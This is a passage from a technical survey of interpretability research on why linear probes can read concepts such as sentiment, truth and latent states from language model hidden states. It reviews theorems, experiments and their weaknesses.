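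However, the comparison is confounded because, on this dataset, the students trained on logits also ended up with a smaller KL divergence from the teacher than the student trained to minimise it. Part of the difference may come from how well each training objective worked rather than from what a given KL divergence allows. On CIFAR-100, a set of ordinary photographs, the mean correlation was about 0.77 for students trained on logits and 0.52 for those trained on KL divergence, but the researchers didn't probe for attributes there.

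None of these experiments used language models, which Nielsen and colleagues leave for future work. Their remedy, matching every logit, also doesn't apply to ordinary pretraining, because a corpus supplies tokens and not the true logits. It can be used in distillation, but it makes the student copy the teacher's estimates for very improbable tokens, and those estimates may be mostly noise.

Models trained with cross-entropy are often linearly similar, as the final layers of the GPT-2 models were. A small KL divergence doesn't guarantee this similarity, so Nielsen and colleagues suggest that other factors contribute, such as what happens early in training.

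## 2024 to 2026: hidden states as probabilities or log-probabilities of latent concepts

Marconato and colleagues proved that distribution-equivalent models share their linear probes, but did not explain why a probe should work on any of them. One possible reason is that latent concepts such as topic and sentiment generate the text, and the hidden state is a linear function of what can be inferred about them from the text. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) derives a linear relation of this kind for the logarithms of the concepts' posterior probabilities. Experiments on transformers trained on hidden Markov models have instead recovered the posterior probabilities themselves. The difference affects which labels a linear probe can recover exactly.

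### From Bayes' rule to log-probabilities

In the model of Liu and colleagues, each text has several discrete concepts, which may depend on one another in any way. A joint setting c gives a value to every concept at once, such as "about films, favourable, in English". The context x and the next token y are independent given c:

p(x, y) = Σ_c p(c) p(x|c) p(y|c).

As in the earlier recovery theorems, this makes the token probabilities linear in the posterior p(c|x). A softmax layer, however, has to produce their logarithms, and the logarithm of a sum is not a sum of logarithms. Bayes' rule offers a way around this. For any single setting c,

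p(y|x) = p(y|c) p(c|x) / p(c|x, y).

The left side doesn't depend on c, so after taking logarithms one can average the right side over c with any weights. Liu and colleagues use the weights p(c|y), which gives

log p(y|x) = Σ_c p(c|y) log p(c|x) + b_y − h_y(x).

Here b_y = Σ_c p(c|y) log p(y|c) is the same in every context, while h_y(x) = Σ_c p(c|y) log p(c|x, y) is not.

If the language model has learned the token probabilities exactly, log p(y|x) is the token's logit minus the logarithm of the partition function. Subtracting the same equation for a reference token y₀ removes the partition function:

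(g(y) − g(y₀))·f(x) = Σ_c [p(c|y) − p(c|y₀)] log p(c|x) + (b_y − b_y₀) − (h_y(x) − h_y₀(x)).

The diversity condition supplies d tokens besides y₀ whose unembedding differences form an invertible matrix L. Let P be the matrix whose rows are the differences p(c|y) − p(c|y₀) for these tokens. Stacking the d equations and multiplying by the inverse of Lᵀ gives Theorem 3.1:

f(x) = A log p(c|x) + b − (Lᵀ)⁻¹ h(x), where A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹ P.

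In this formula, log p(c|x) is a vector with one entry for each joint setting of c, and h(x) collects the differences h_y(x) − h_y₀(x). The equation is exact whenever all the probabilities are positive, but it makes the hidden state approximately linear in the log-posterior only if the last term, the remainder, is small.

### When the remainder is small

Liu and colleagues make the remainder vanish with three assumptions:

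- The context and the next token together almost determine the setting. If η is the probability that p(c|x, y) leaves for all settings except the most probable one, η approaches zero.
- The total variation distance between p(c|y) and p(c|y₀) is small for each of the d tokens, and shrinks faster than 1/|log η|.
- The logarithms of p(c|x, y) and p(c|x, y₀) differ by at most δ for every setting (the coverage condition), and δ approaches zero.

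Each entry of h(x) is then at most about 2 × (total variation distance) × |log η| + δ. The factor |log η| arises because the improbable settings have very negative log-probabilities. The paper also states the result for η = 0, but some of the logarithms are then generally infinite, so the limit is the useful case.

The coverage condition is much stronger than it looks. Rearranging Bayes' rule gives

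log [p(y|x) / p(y₀|x)] = log [p(y|c) / p(y₀|c)] − log [p(c|x, y) / p(c|x, y₀)].

For a fixed c, the first term on the right is the same in every context, and the second is between −δ and δ. The log-ratio of the two tokens' probabilities can therefore vary by at most 2δ across contexts. In an earlier example, "good" was three times as probable as "boring" after a favourable review and a fifth as probable after a hostile one. The ratio changed by a factor of 15 and its logarithm by 2.7, so δ would have to be at least 1.35.

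Choosing other tokens doesn't avoid the problem. Their unembedding differences must span the whole space, so if all their log-ratios are nearly constant, the hidden state is nearly constant too, unless L is close to singular. As δ approaches zero, the remainder vanishes, but so does everything else in the hidden state that varies with the text, and the proof doesn't show that the remainder is smaller than this other variation.

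The log-posterior form does hold exactly when each chosen token can come from only one setting. Then p(c|x, y) is 1 for that setting, h(x) is zero, and each log-ratio of token probabilities is a difference between two log-posteriors plus a constant. This case completely violates the second assumption, because the total variation distance between tokens from different settings is 1.

At the other extreme, each token reveals very little about the setting. Write p(y|c) = u(y)(1 + s·v(y, c)) with a small s. Then

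log p(y|x) ≈ log u(y) + s Σ_c v(y, c) p(c|x),

which is linear in the posterior itself. The same softmax layer can thus lead to either form, depending on how much a single token reveals about the concepts.

### What a probe for one concept needs

Even if the remainder is negligible, inverting A could not recover the whole log-posterior. Thirty binary concepts have more than a billion joint settings, while a hidden state has a few thousand coordinates. Each row of P also sums to zero, so adding a constant to all the log-probabilities does not change the output of A.

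A probe for one concept needs much less. Suppose the concepts are binary and independent given the text. The log-probability of a setting is then the sum of the log-probabilities of its values. Because A ignores constants, the hidden state simplifies to

f(x) ≈ Σ_k λ_k(x) a_k + b, where λ_k(x) = log [p(concept k is 1 | x) / p(concept k is 0 | x)],

and a_k is the sum of A's columns for the settings in which concept k is 1. Thirty concepts now require 30 directions instead of a billion. A probe w recovers the log-odds of concept k if w·a_k = 1 and w·a_j = 0 for every other concept j. Such a w exists as long as a_k is not a linear combination of the other directions.

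Corollary 4.3 is a related result for concepts with any number of values. It applies to two contexts that differ only in concept k, when each context almost determines every concept. Let B_k be the matrix that copies the log-probability of each value of concept k to all the joint settings with that value. By the corollary, a linear classifier can separate the two contexts using weights W for which W A B_k is approximately the identity. The other concepts' contributions cancel within such a pair but not between arbitrary texts, so a probe for ordinary use also has to be insensitive to the other concepts.

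The proof also has a gap. It shows that when a text almost determines the concepts, their joint posterior has a small KL divergence from the product of the separate posteriors. It then treats the logarithms of the two as nearly equal, which does not follow. Suppose two binary concepts have one joint setting with probability 0.997 and the other three with 0.001 each. The product gives the setting where both concepts take their unlikely values a probability of only 0.000004. The logarithms for that setting differ by 5.5, even though the KL divergence is only about 0.005 nats. Rare words caused a similar problem for Wu and colleagues. It is safer to assume that the concepts are close to independent given the text, even in unlikely combinations.

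### Word pairs and concept directions

Liu and colleagues first tested the theory on simulated data. They drew binary concepts from random causal graphs, turned them into binary observations, and trained a three-layer network to predict a masked observation from the rest. With three concepts, adding observed variables made the concepts easier to infer, and a logistic regression on the network's features identified them more accurately. The results also held for graphs of four to eight concepts with different numbers of links. However, classification accuracy for a binary concept doesn't show whether the features encode probabilities or log-probabilities, because a threshold on a probability is also a threshold on its log-odds.

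They tested real language models on 27 concepts from earlier work, each with between 4 and 228 word pairs, such as "actor" and "actress" for gender or "April" and "avril" for language. For each concept, they took the average difference between the hidden states of the two words in each pair as the concept's direction, and separately trained a logistic regression probe to tell which side of a pair a hidden state came from. They scaled all the vectors to length 1 and took the inner product of every concept direction with every probe. In models from the Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek-R1 families, the 27 × 27 matrix of inner products was close to the identity, so each probe lined up with its own concept's direction and much less with the others.

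Computing both vectors from the same words could inflate this agreement. A repeat of the test on five Pythia and three Llama-2 models therefore used half of each concept's pairs to compute the direction and the other half to train the probe. The pattern remained, and probes trained on shuffled labels did not reproduce it. It also appeared for eight noisier concepts, including positive versus negative words.

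This is good evidence that the models have a consistent direction for each concept. It is weaker evidence for the theorem, because a logistic regression tends to line up with the difference between class means anyway. When the classes are balanced, the first gradient step from zero weights points exactly along that difference, and a strong penalty keeps the solution close to that direction. Hidden states linear in the posterior would also pass this test.

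The paper's check of the theorem's assumptions is less convincing. Liu and colleagues normalised the outputs of their 27 probes to sum to one and used the result as a stand-in for the posterior. The theorem needs η to be near zero, but their estimate was 0.75, even though they took it from the 5% point of the distribution, where the posterior is unusually concentrated. The estimated product of total variation distance and |log η| was below 0.09 for every concept, but largely because an η of 0.75 makes |log η| only 0.29.

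The probes also served as a reference for sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder learns, without labels, to reconstruct each hidden state from a few of its features, here 32,768 in total. If a feature corresponds to a single concept, its activation should correlate with the probe's output for that concept. Liu and colleagues matched features to concepts in three Pythia models and found average correlations below 0.8 for all four types of autoencoder they tried. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the averages ranged from 0.70 to 0.77. The supervised probes therefore found concepts that no single autoencoder feature matched well, although probe errors may explain some of the mismatch.

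### Transformers that contain the posterior itself

The evidence for the probability form comes mostly from hidden Markov models, where researchers can calculate the exact posterior. Shai and colleagues recovered the posterior of the three-state process Mess3 from the last layer with a mean squared error of 0.0004 before the final normalisation step and 0.0003 after it. For their process with two random bits and a check bit, no single layer was enough to recover the posterior.

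Accurate prediction doesn't require this linearity. Shai and colleagues cite a hand-built transformer for the check-bit process that predicts perfectly, even though its posterior is not linear in its internal states. The linear form in trained networks must therefore come partly from training, or from the way the architecture computes the posterior.

*Emergent World Beliefs* (2025), a study of transformers in games of chance, gives one argument for probabilities and another for log-probabilities. The distribution of the next observation is linear in the posterior, so a network that represents the posterior can compute its predictions with a linear map. But when a network must distinguish between two fixed hypotheses, the log-likelihood ratio is the natural quantity to track, because each new observation adds to it.

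If the state never changes, adding the evidence as logarithms gives the correct probabilities. Suppose two hypotheses start with equal probability, and each of two independent tokens alone would raise the first to 0.8. Each token adds log 4 to the log-odds, so the total is log 16 and the probability is 0.94. Adding the two changes in probability would give 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.1. When the state can change, each step also mixes the probabilities according to the transition matrix, an operation that is linear in the probabilities but not in their logarithms.

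A transformer's attention can produce the incorrect sum as an intermediate step. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, trained one-layer transformers on several versions of Mess3. After the attention step, the network's states closely matched a formula that starts from the long-run distribution and adds a separate correction for each earlier token:

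P(state now) + Σ_s [P(state now | token s) − P(state now)].

If the latent state moves to each of the other two states with probability x, a token's correction is multiplied by 1 − 3x at every step, or 0.55 when x is 0.15. The network's attention weights decayed at about this rate. This produced a different fractal from the posterior's, which the multilayer perceptron after attention then reshaped to match the true posterior. A linear probe can therefore fit the posterior at one point in a layer but fail to fit it a few operations earlier.

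Longer training doesn't seem to make the match perfect. Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, trained 16 transformers on Mess3 for 10 million steps, ten times as long as Shai and colleagues had. Both the excess prediction loss and the error of a linear probe for the posterior kept falling, roughly as power laws. But in a single run of 100 million steps, the probe's error later rose and then appeared to level off. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that the network may be converging to an approximation of the posterior, because a finite transformer can't express the posterior exactly.

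Networks trained on hidden Markov models can also avoid storing every joint setting. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five independent processes, each with three latent dimensions, into a single stream of 432 tokens. The joint posterior varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while the five separate posteriors need only 10. After training, about 10 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's activations, and linear regression recovered all five posteriors. This happened even in a network wide enough for the joint posterior. When the processes were slightly dependent, the networks still began with the separate posteriors and added dimensions later.

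Matches have been rougher with larger models and more natural text. Dai and colleagues used a linear probe to reconstruct the posterior at layer 20 of a pretrained language model as it read sequences from a hidden Markov model. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had a language model write ordinary-looking documents while steering it at every token towards one of eight unrelated features. The active feature stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise switched to a neighbouring one on a ring.

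A 110-million-parameter transformer trained on this text learned to track the active feature. Ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) explained 49% of the variance in the exact posterior at the best layer. Its top prediction was right 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer. But the regression still explained 41% of the variance for a transformer trained on text where the feature could jump anywhere on the ring. Most of the fit therefore came from recognising the active feature from recent tokens, and only a small part from learning how the feature moves.

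### A straight boundary that becomes a curve

With two latent states, whether the hidden state encodes probabilities or log-probabilities makes little difference to a classifier. If π is the probability of the first state, then π ≥ t exactly when log [π/(1 − π)] ≥ log [t/(1 − t)], so a probe can replace a threshold of 0.7 on the probability with one of about 0.85 on the log-odds.

With three states the two forms can come apart. Suppose a reviewer is delighted, pleased or hostile with probabilities π₁, π₂ and π₃ given the text, and the label is positive when

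π₁ + π₂ ≥ π₃.

This rule is linear in the posterior, so it fits Wei and colleagues' definition of the true label. Now let the hidden state contain the log-odds a = log(π₁/π₃) and b = log(π₂/π₃). Dividing the rule by π₃ turns it into

exp(a) + exp(b) ≥ 1,

which has a curved boundary. Three texts are enough to defeat every linear probe on a and b:

| Text | π₁, π₂, π₃ | a, b | True label |
|---|---|---|---|
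| First | 0.495, 0.009, 0.495 | 0, −4 | positive |
| Second | 0.009, 0.495, 0.495 | −4, 0 | positive |
| Third | 0.107, 0.107, 0.787 | −2, −2 | negative |

The third text's log-odds are the average of the other two texts' log-odds. A linear probe therefore gives it the average of their scores, so a probe that labels the other two positive must label the third positive too.

A rule can also be linear in log-odds but not in the posterior. The rule a + b ≥ 0 has a straight boundary in log-odds, but in terms of the posterior it is π₁π₂ ≥ π₃², which has a curved boundary. A rule that compares only two states, such as π₁ ≥ π₂, has a straight boundary in both forms.

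A researcher who suspects the log form can handle the curve by training a softmax probe to predict all three attitudes, then adding its probabilities for "delighted" and "pleased". Each score is linear in a and b, and the softmax turns the scores back into probabilities before the addition. This requires labels for all three attitudes, and the combined classifier is no longer linear. A linear probe may do well enough if few texts fall between the curve and the best straight line.

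The same difficulty can arise for a single concept in Liu and colleagues' theory. The probability that a review is favourable is a sum over every topic, language and style it might have. If those concepts are independent of sentiment given the text, the sum simplifies and the log-odds of sentiment are linear in the hidden state. Otherwise the log-odds contain the logarithm of a sum, and the boundary between favourable and unfavourable reviews can be curved.

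### Do the two findings conflict?

They don't conflict in Mess3, because the theorem doesn't apply to that network. The diversity condition requires at least 65 tokens for a 64-dimensional hidden state, and Mess3 has three. Three tokens have only two independent log-ratios, so the predictions depend on two dimensions of the normalised final state. The other 62 dimensions can contain anything left over from earlier computation.

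Even those two dimensions don't exactly match the posterior or the log-posterior. The probability that the next token is A is 0.114 + 0.659π₁, where π₁ is the posterior probability of the latent state that favours A, and the other tokens follow the same pattern. The softmax layer therefore needs differences between the values log(0.114 + 0.659π_i). Unlike the log-posterior, these stay finite when π_i is zero, but they are not linear in the posterior.

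A linear readout from these two dimensions should thus give a distorted posterior. Suppose we scale the readout to be correct when a state is certain. After a long run of A followed by a single B, the true posterior is about (0.570, 0.395, 0.035), but the readout gives about (0.602, 0.462, −0.064). The mean squared error for this sequence is about 0.005, many times larger than the average error Shai and colleagues reported.

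Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, found such a distortion in the network that Shai and colleagues had trained. They compared directions found by ordinary least squares, by ridge regression, and by a search for the directions that best steer the network's output. To test each set, they shifted the hidden state along it to represent a different posterior, and checked whether the next-token probabilities changed accordingly. The errors are mean squared errors:

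| Method | Error in the posterior | Error in the output after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 0.00009 | 0.214 |
| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Search for steering directions | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

The least-squares probe recovered the posterior almost perfectly, but shifting the hidden state along the probe's directions had virtually no effect on the output. The directions that did control the output gave a visibly distorted posterior, with errors about as large as one would expect from the logarithms of the next-token probabilities. Emneby and colleagues don't test whether these logarithms explain the distortion.

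Their analysis of least squares explains how one probe can be so accurate and so ineffective. Along each principal component of the hidden states, the probe's weight is

(covariance with the target) / (variance + penalty),

with no penalty for ordinary least squares. A component that hardly varies can therefore get an enormous weight even if its covariance with the posterior is tiny. A penalty removes such weights and leaves those on high-variance components almost unchanged. The least-squares probe probably reads much the same distorted posterior from the high-variance components as ridge regression does, then uses the nearly constant ones to correct it. It still predicted well on held-out sequences, so the correction was not simply overfitting.

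There is less room for this at the last layer of a large language model, because the vocabulary has many more tokens than the hidden state has dimensions. Under the diversity condition, every direction of the final hidden state then affects some prediction. The form a concept takes there should depend on the tokens. The log-posterior is a good approximation if some words nearly identify the concept, while the posterior is a good approximation if every word is only slightly more likely under one value of the concept than another. Liu and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover the middle layers.

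A direct test would fit both the posterior and its logarithm to the same layers of one model, using a concept with at least three values and a known posterior. Jerpelea's corpus has such a concept, with eight values, but the regression there fit only the posterior.

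## 2024 to 2026: which features training makes linearly readable

The results about log-posteriors and shared probes apply to models that already predict tokens exactly. They don't explain why some features become linearly readable during training and others don't. Since 2024, researchers have looked for explanations in the optimiser, the training text and the network's architecture.

### Gradient descent and concept directions

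In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) study a model of text with binary concepts, such as whether a word is royal or female. Each combination of concept values has its own token. A context determines some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines that the next word is royal, but not whether it is "king" or "queen".

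A concept is linear in the unembedding vectors if changing its value, with all other concepts fixed, always moves the vector in the same direction. For example, g(queen) − g(king) should be parallel to g(woman) − g(man). The definition for hidden states is similar, but it compares contexts that imply opposite values of the concept.

Their first theorem assumes that the model gives a concept the same log-odds in every context that doesn't determine it, as it should if the concepts are independent. These log-odds are the inner product of the hidden state with a difference such as g(queen) − g(king). All the differences for the concept therefore have the same inner product with each of these hidden states, so they have the same projection onto the span of those states.

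This helps explain word analogies but explains little about probes. The projection removes any direction that appears only in contexts that determine the concept's value, and a probe may need those directions. If the concept's two values are equally likely, the log-odds are zero, and so is the whole projection.

The main result concerns contexts that do settle the concept. If the next word must be female, the true probability of "king" is zero, so the gap between the logits of "queen" and "king" has to keep growing during training. Let f₁ and f₀ be the hidden states of two contexts that settle the concept as 1 and as 0, and let Δ be the unembedding difference for one pair of words. Jiang and colleagues isolate this part of training as minimising

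Σ_Δ [exp(−Δ·f₁) + exp(Δ·f₀)].

If the hidden states are fixed, every Δ is trained to separate f₁ from f₀. An earlier result about gradient descent on this kind of loss shows that the direction of Δ approaches that of the largest-margin separator. That direction is unique, so the Δs for all the word pairs end up parallel.

For example, let f₁ = (1, 0) and f₀ = (0, 1), and let two word pairs start with perpendicular differences, (0, 2) and (3, 0). If gradient descent takes very small steps, the differences after 10 units of time are (2.40, −2.32) and (3.40, −2.40), with a cosine of 0.99. Both approach the direction of f₁ − f₀ = (1, −1).

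Jiang and colleagues prove that when gradient descent also trains the hidden states, the unembedding differences align with f₁ − f₀, provided that all these vectors start perpendicular and equally long. The difference g(queen) − g(king) could then serve as a probe's weights. To work on arbitrary texts, the probe must also ignore other concepts. Another of their theorems concerns two unrelated concepts. If the model's probabilities are exact, settling one concept doesn't change the log-odds of the other, so the resulting change in the hidden state is perpendicular to the other concept's unembedding difference.

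The simulations used random dependencies among three to seven concepts, so the equal-log-odds assumption generally failed. Still, the average cosine between difference vectors for the same concept was at least 0.97, within each space and between the two. This consistency depended on the variety of training contexts. In one experiment with three concepts, training used only contexts that determined the values of the first two, and the direction for the second then depended on the value of the first.

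The evidence from LLaMA-2-7B was much weaker. Jiang and colleagues averaged the differences between the model's hidden states for the same sentences in two languages, then compared the result with 27 concept directions from word pairs. The French–Spanish sentence direction was closest to the word directions for pairs of languages, but the cosines were no higher than about 0.35. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have much smaller cosines, around 0.02. The model's directions for different concepts were nearly perpendicular, but Lee and colleagues note in their survey of the linear representation hypothesis that most random directions in a space that large are too.

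### How often the training text contains a fact

Gradient descent alone doesn't explain why some concepts become linear and others don't, because it acts on all of them. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 factual relations, such as a country's largest city or the instrument a musician plays.

For "Miles Davis plays the trumpet", let s be the hidden state of "Miles Davis" in a middle layer, and o the final hidden state from which the model predicts "trumpet". They approximated the computation between the two as

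o ≈ Ws + b,

where W comes from the network's own derivatives, averaged over eight examples of the relation. W therefore isn't a probe trained on labels. To test it, they used it to edit the hidden state of one subject so that the model would give another subject's answer, such as "guitar" for Miles Davis. They call the success rate of these edits causality.

Causality had a correlation of 0.82 with the logarithm of how often a relation's subjects and objects appeared together in the training text. The correlation was only 0.66 with the frequency of the subjects and 0.59 with that of the objects. Average causality exceeded 0.9 once the subjects and objects of a relation had appeared together often enough:

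| Model | Average number of joint appearances |
|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 1,097 |
| OLMo-7B | 1,998 |
| OLMo-1B | 4,447 |

In the OLMo models, relations above the threshold had high causality even at early checkpoints, so the number of exposures seems to matter more than the total amount of training. The larger models needed fewer exposures, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

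A model can also recall facts without a good linear map. OLMo-7B correctly named a star's constellation 84% of the time after seeing five examples, yet causality for that relation was only 44%. A star and its constellation had appeared together about 21 times on average. Conversely, the food-to-country relation reached 65% causality at a point in training when accuracy was only 42%.

Nobody has varied the frequency of a fact while holding the rest of the training text fixed, so these results are correlations. Frequent relations may also be easier to represent for other reasons, such as having fewer possible answers. Still, the association is strong enough to carry over between models. Merullo and colleagues fitted a regression on OLMo to predict how often an object had appeared in training, then applied it to GPT-J. Its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count 65% of the time,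 compared with 42% for a regression that used only the model's accuracy and log-probabilities. Individual estimates could be far off. The regression estimated that "Princess Diana" had appeared 5,826 times based on the fact about Prince William's mother and 131 times based on the one about Prince Harry's, when the true count was 27,094.

### Commonness times usefulness

Frequency can't be the whole explanation, because a common feature may not help to predict anything. *Cross-Entropy Induces Linear Representations* (2026) considers a network with a fixed dictionary of interactions between features, which must pass through a low-dimensional bottleneck. An interaction could be the combination of "not" and "good", which has a meaning that neither word has alone. In this network, cross-entropy favours the interactions that are both common in the data and useful for prediction. In the simplest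 case, where the interactions are orthogonal, each one's priority is its frequency multiplied by its usefulness.

A rough calculation shows how such a product can arise. Suppose a feature is present in a fraction q of contexts and slightly changes the logits when it is. If the hidden state leaves the feature out, the best the model can do is apply the average change in every context. This raises the cross-entropy by about

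½ q(1 − q) V,

where V is the variance of the logit changes across tokens, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. A feature present in half of contexts with V = 0.01 costs 0.00125 nats to leave out. One present in 2% of contexts with V = 0.1 costs 0.00098 nats. If there is room for only one, the model should keep the first, although the second has a much larger effect whenever it occurs.

Ranking interactions one at a time doesn't make sense when they are correlated, so the general result identifies a subspace after whitening, which rescales the data to remove correlations and give every direction the same variance. The subspace is the same however a researcher names the features. For example, one researcher might describe reviews by how favourable and how emphatic they are, and another by how much they praise and how much they complain.

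The predicted directions were the most linearly readable in synthetic data, transformers trained for the purpose and pretrained language models. In the controlled settings, they were also the most effective and selective directions for steering the model's behaviour. The theory fixes the dictionary in advance, so it explains which interactions the bottleneck preserves but not how a network learns to compute them.

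*How Cross-Entropy Learns Data Modes* (2026) finds a similar order of priority in a two-layer linear network with orthogonal inputs and classes of unequal size. As the strength of regularisation varies, the main patterns in the data appear in the solution one after another.

### Why a truth direction may need normalisation

Many experiments have found that a linear probe can separate true statements from false ones. Knowing whether a finished sentence is true helps predict what follows if true statements tend to appear near other true ones, and false statements near other false ones. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, checked for this pattern in a collection of articles in which annotators had marked each event as certain to have happened, certain not to have happened, or uncertain. Only 2.1% of events were marked as certain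 not to have happened, but two events from the same article were both marked that way about twice as often as chance would predict.

They then studied artificial texts that each contain two facts, such as "France Paris Italy Rome". With probability ρ both answers are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that detects whether the first answer is correct can predict the second one better. When there are many possible answers, this reduces the loss on the second answer by the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability ρ, which is 0.69 nats when ρ is 0.5 and 0.056 nats when ρ is 0.99.

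In their simplest transformer, a single attention layer gives equal weight to every token so far. After the first answer, the hidden state is therefore a sum of one vector that depends on the subject and another that depends on the answer:

h(subject, answer) = a(subject) + b(answer).

No linear probe on this state can detect truth. Adding up the states for two true and two false statements gives

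h(France, Paris) + h(Italy, Rome) = h(France, Rome) + h(Italy, Paris).

The two true statements therefore have the same total score as the two false ones, whatever the probe's weights, so a probe can't put both true statements above its threshold and both false ones below it.

Layer normalisation makes truth linearly readable in this model by dividing the hidden state by its length. Training produces a weight matrix that makes the contributions of a subject and its correct answer partly cancel, so true statements have shorter hidden states than false ones. Length isn't linear in the hidden state, but dividing by it makes every component that true and false statements share larger for the true ones. If all the coefficients in the construction are 1, the component that marks the token's position is 0.71 for every true statement after normalisation and 0.58 for every false one, so a threshold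 on that component is a linear probe for truth.

The same division makes the model more confident after a true statement, because a shorter vector produces larger logits. The probe's signal is therefore a by-product of how the network adjusts its confidence.

Ravfogel and colleagues also trained a one-layer network with trainable embeddings and attention, using 512 subjects, 512 answers and ρ = 0.99. Training went through two phases. Within about 1,000 batches, the network had memorised the correct answers and gave them a probability near 1 even after a false statement. Only after about 7,500 batches did truth become linearly readable, and it did so quite suddenly. At about the same time, the network began to lower the probability of the correct answer after false statements. Probes worked only on the normalised hidden states. Raising ρ to 0.999 delayed the second phase, and it never occurred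 when the training data had no false statements.

Small transformers trained on ordinary factual sentences, one relation at a time, went through the same phases when each text contained either two true sentences or two false ones. In LLaMA3-8B, a large pretrained model, putting two false sentences before a question, rather than two true ones, lowered the probability of the correct answer by a factor of 4.55. This fits the theory but is less specific evidence for it, because a model that simply imitates the pattern of the preceding sentences would do the same.

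"True" in these experiments means the answer that usually follows a subject in the training text, so a falsehood repeated often enough in that text would count as true. Ravfogel and colleagues regard their mechanism as one of several that could produce a truth direction.

### Features that don't help predict the next token

A model often computes features that make no difference to its next prediction. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, explain this by splitting the training gradient at a given layer and position into three parts:

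- **Direct learning** comes from the effect of the hidden state on the very next token.
- **Pre-caching** comes from its effect on later tokens, because attention at later positions can read it.
- **Circuit sharing** comes from everything that doesn't pass through this hidden state. It still matters because the network uses the same weights at every position.

In a film review, for example, the reviewer's attitude may not affect the word after "The director". But the hidden state at "director" can still contain the attitude, either because a later position uses it to predict the verdict, or because the weights that compute attitude near the verdict also run at "director".

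In one experiment, researchers trained two-layer transformers on sequences whose first half was random. Each token in the second half was one of the most frequent tokens of the first half. Knowing the most frequent token so far doesn't help predict the random half, but probes could still recover it there. The probes did worst when the researchers both blocked gradients from later positions and used separate weights for the two halves. Restoring either source of training signal, the gradients or the shared weights, improved the probes.

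They then trained a transformer to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and probed it for the contents of each square. Some squares don't affect which moves are legal next. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for how much each part of the gradient contributed to the final representation of a square, with positive values for contributions that helped to build it:

| Part of the gradient | Squares that affect the next move | Squares that don't |
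|---|---|---|
| Direct learning | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-caching | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Circuit sharing | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

Direct learning made no detectable contribution to the model's representation of squares that didn't matter for the next move, but the other two parts did contribute. Probes could therefore read these squares, though less accurately than the rest. The difference in accuracy grew with depth, probably because later layers are more specialised for predicting the next move. This is another possible reason why probes often work best in the middle layers.

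In language models, how much pre-caching contributes depends on the feature. Blocking pre-caching in small models trained on children's stories raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29, but probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations did about as well as before, so direct learning seems to be enough for simple syntax. Pre-caching contributed much more to a feature that recorded how far into the story a token was.

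Rofin and colleagues couldn't retrain a large model in this way, so they removed individual features from Gemma 2 and measured the ratio between the effect on later tokens and the effect on the next token. Features related to code and other formal text were more likely to have a very high or very low ratio. This result describes the trained model and is only indirect evidence of how the features arose.

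These results help explain why probes can succeed on labels that aren't natural tasks in Saunshi and colleagues' sense. A label may be nearly unrelated to the next-token distribution at the probe's position and still help predict later tokens.

### Does a linear output layer force features to be linear?

In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue more ambitiously that a transformer's architecture makes linear features unavoidable. Several of its components read the hidden state linearly, including the unembedding matrix and the part of attention that copies information between positions. They prove that any feature a network passes through such a component must lie in a linear subspace that is the same in every context.

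The proof assumes most of what it concludes. By definition, a feature is communicable only if a fixed weighted sum of the component's outputs, such as the logits, gives the feature's value in every context. Such a sum is already a linear probe on the hidden state. The theorem describes the subspace that this probe reads, but does not explain why sentiment, truth or any other particular feature should meet the definition.

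They trained a two-layer transformer to do division modulo 97, with a nonlinear network as its output head instead of the usual linear layer. The head reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same hidden states reached about 20%, compared with about 1% for random guessing. In other runs, where training happened to arrange the numbers in a circular pattern, the linear probe also succeeded.

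A network can therefore compute an answer accurately without making it linearly readable. This couldn't happen if the output layer were linear, because that layer would itself be a linear probe with 95% accuracy. That argument applies only to what the output layer predicts. Nonlinear layers inside the network can use features that no linear probe would find, and Saurez and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem may not hold for features that control which positions the model attends to.

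They also report that the hidden state of a word such as "France" can help classify descriptions like "the country of the Eiffel Tower" without any training. In LLaMA3-8B, this method was 83% accurate for five countries and 52% for six emotions. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best attention head on each task. The results are evidence that the word and its descriptions share directions, but they don't show that the architecture requires them to.

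Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, start from a more specific structure. They suppose that a hidden state binds each word to its role in the sentence:

h = W vec(Σ_i f_i r_iᵀ) + b.

Here f_i is a vector for the word, r_i is a vector for its role, and vec turns the resulting matrix into one long vector. This encoding distinguishes "the linguist will see the chef" from the same sentence with the two people swapped, which a plain sum of word vectors can't do. If the role vectors are linearly independent and W loses no information, a linear map can recover the word in each role.

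For sentences with one fixed structure, this formula explained more than 90% of the variance in three embedding models and more than 60% in three language models. Linear probes calculated from the fitted formula did about as well as trained ones. Zhang and McCoy give a reason why probes work on hidden states that fit the formula, but they don't explain why training should produce such states.

### Features that don't fit a single direction

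Some features clearly aren't single directions, and Lee and colleagues list several in their survey. GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, and GPT-J, Pythia and LLaMA3 models arrange numbers in a spiral when adding them. Some recurrent networks store a token's position in nested shells.

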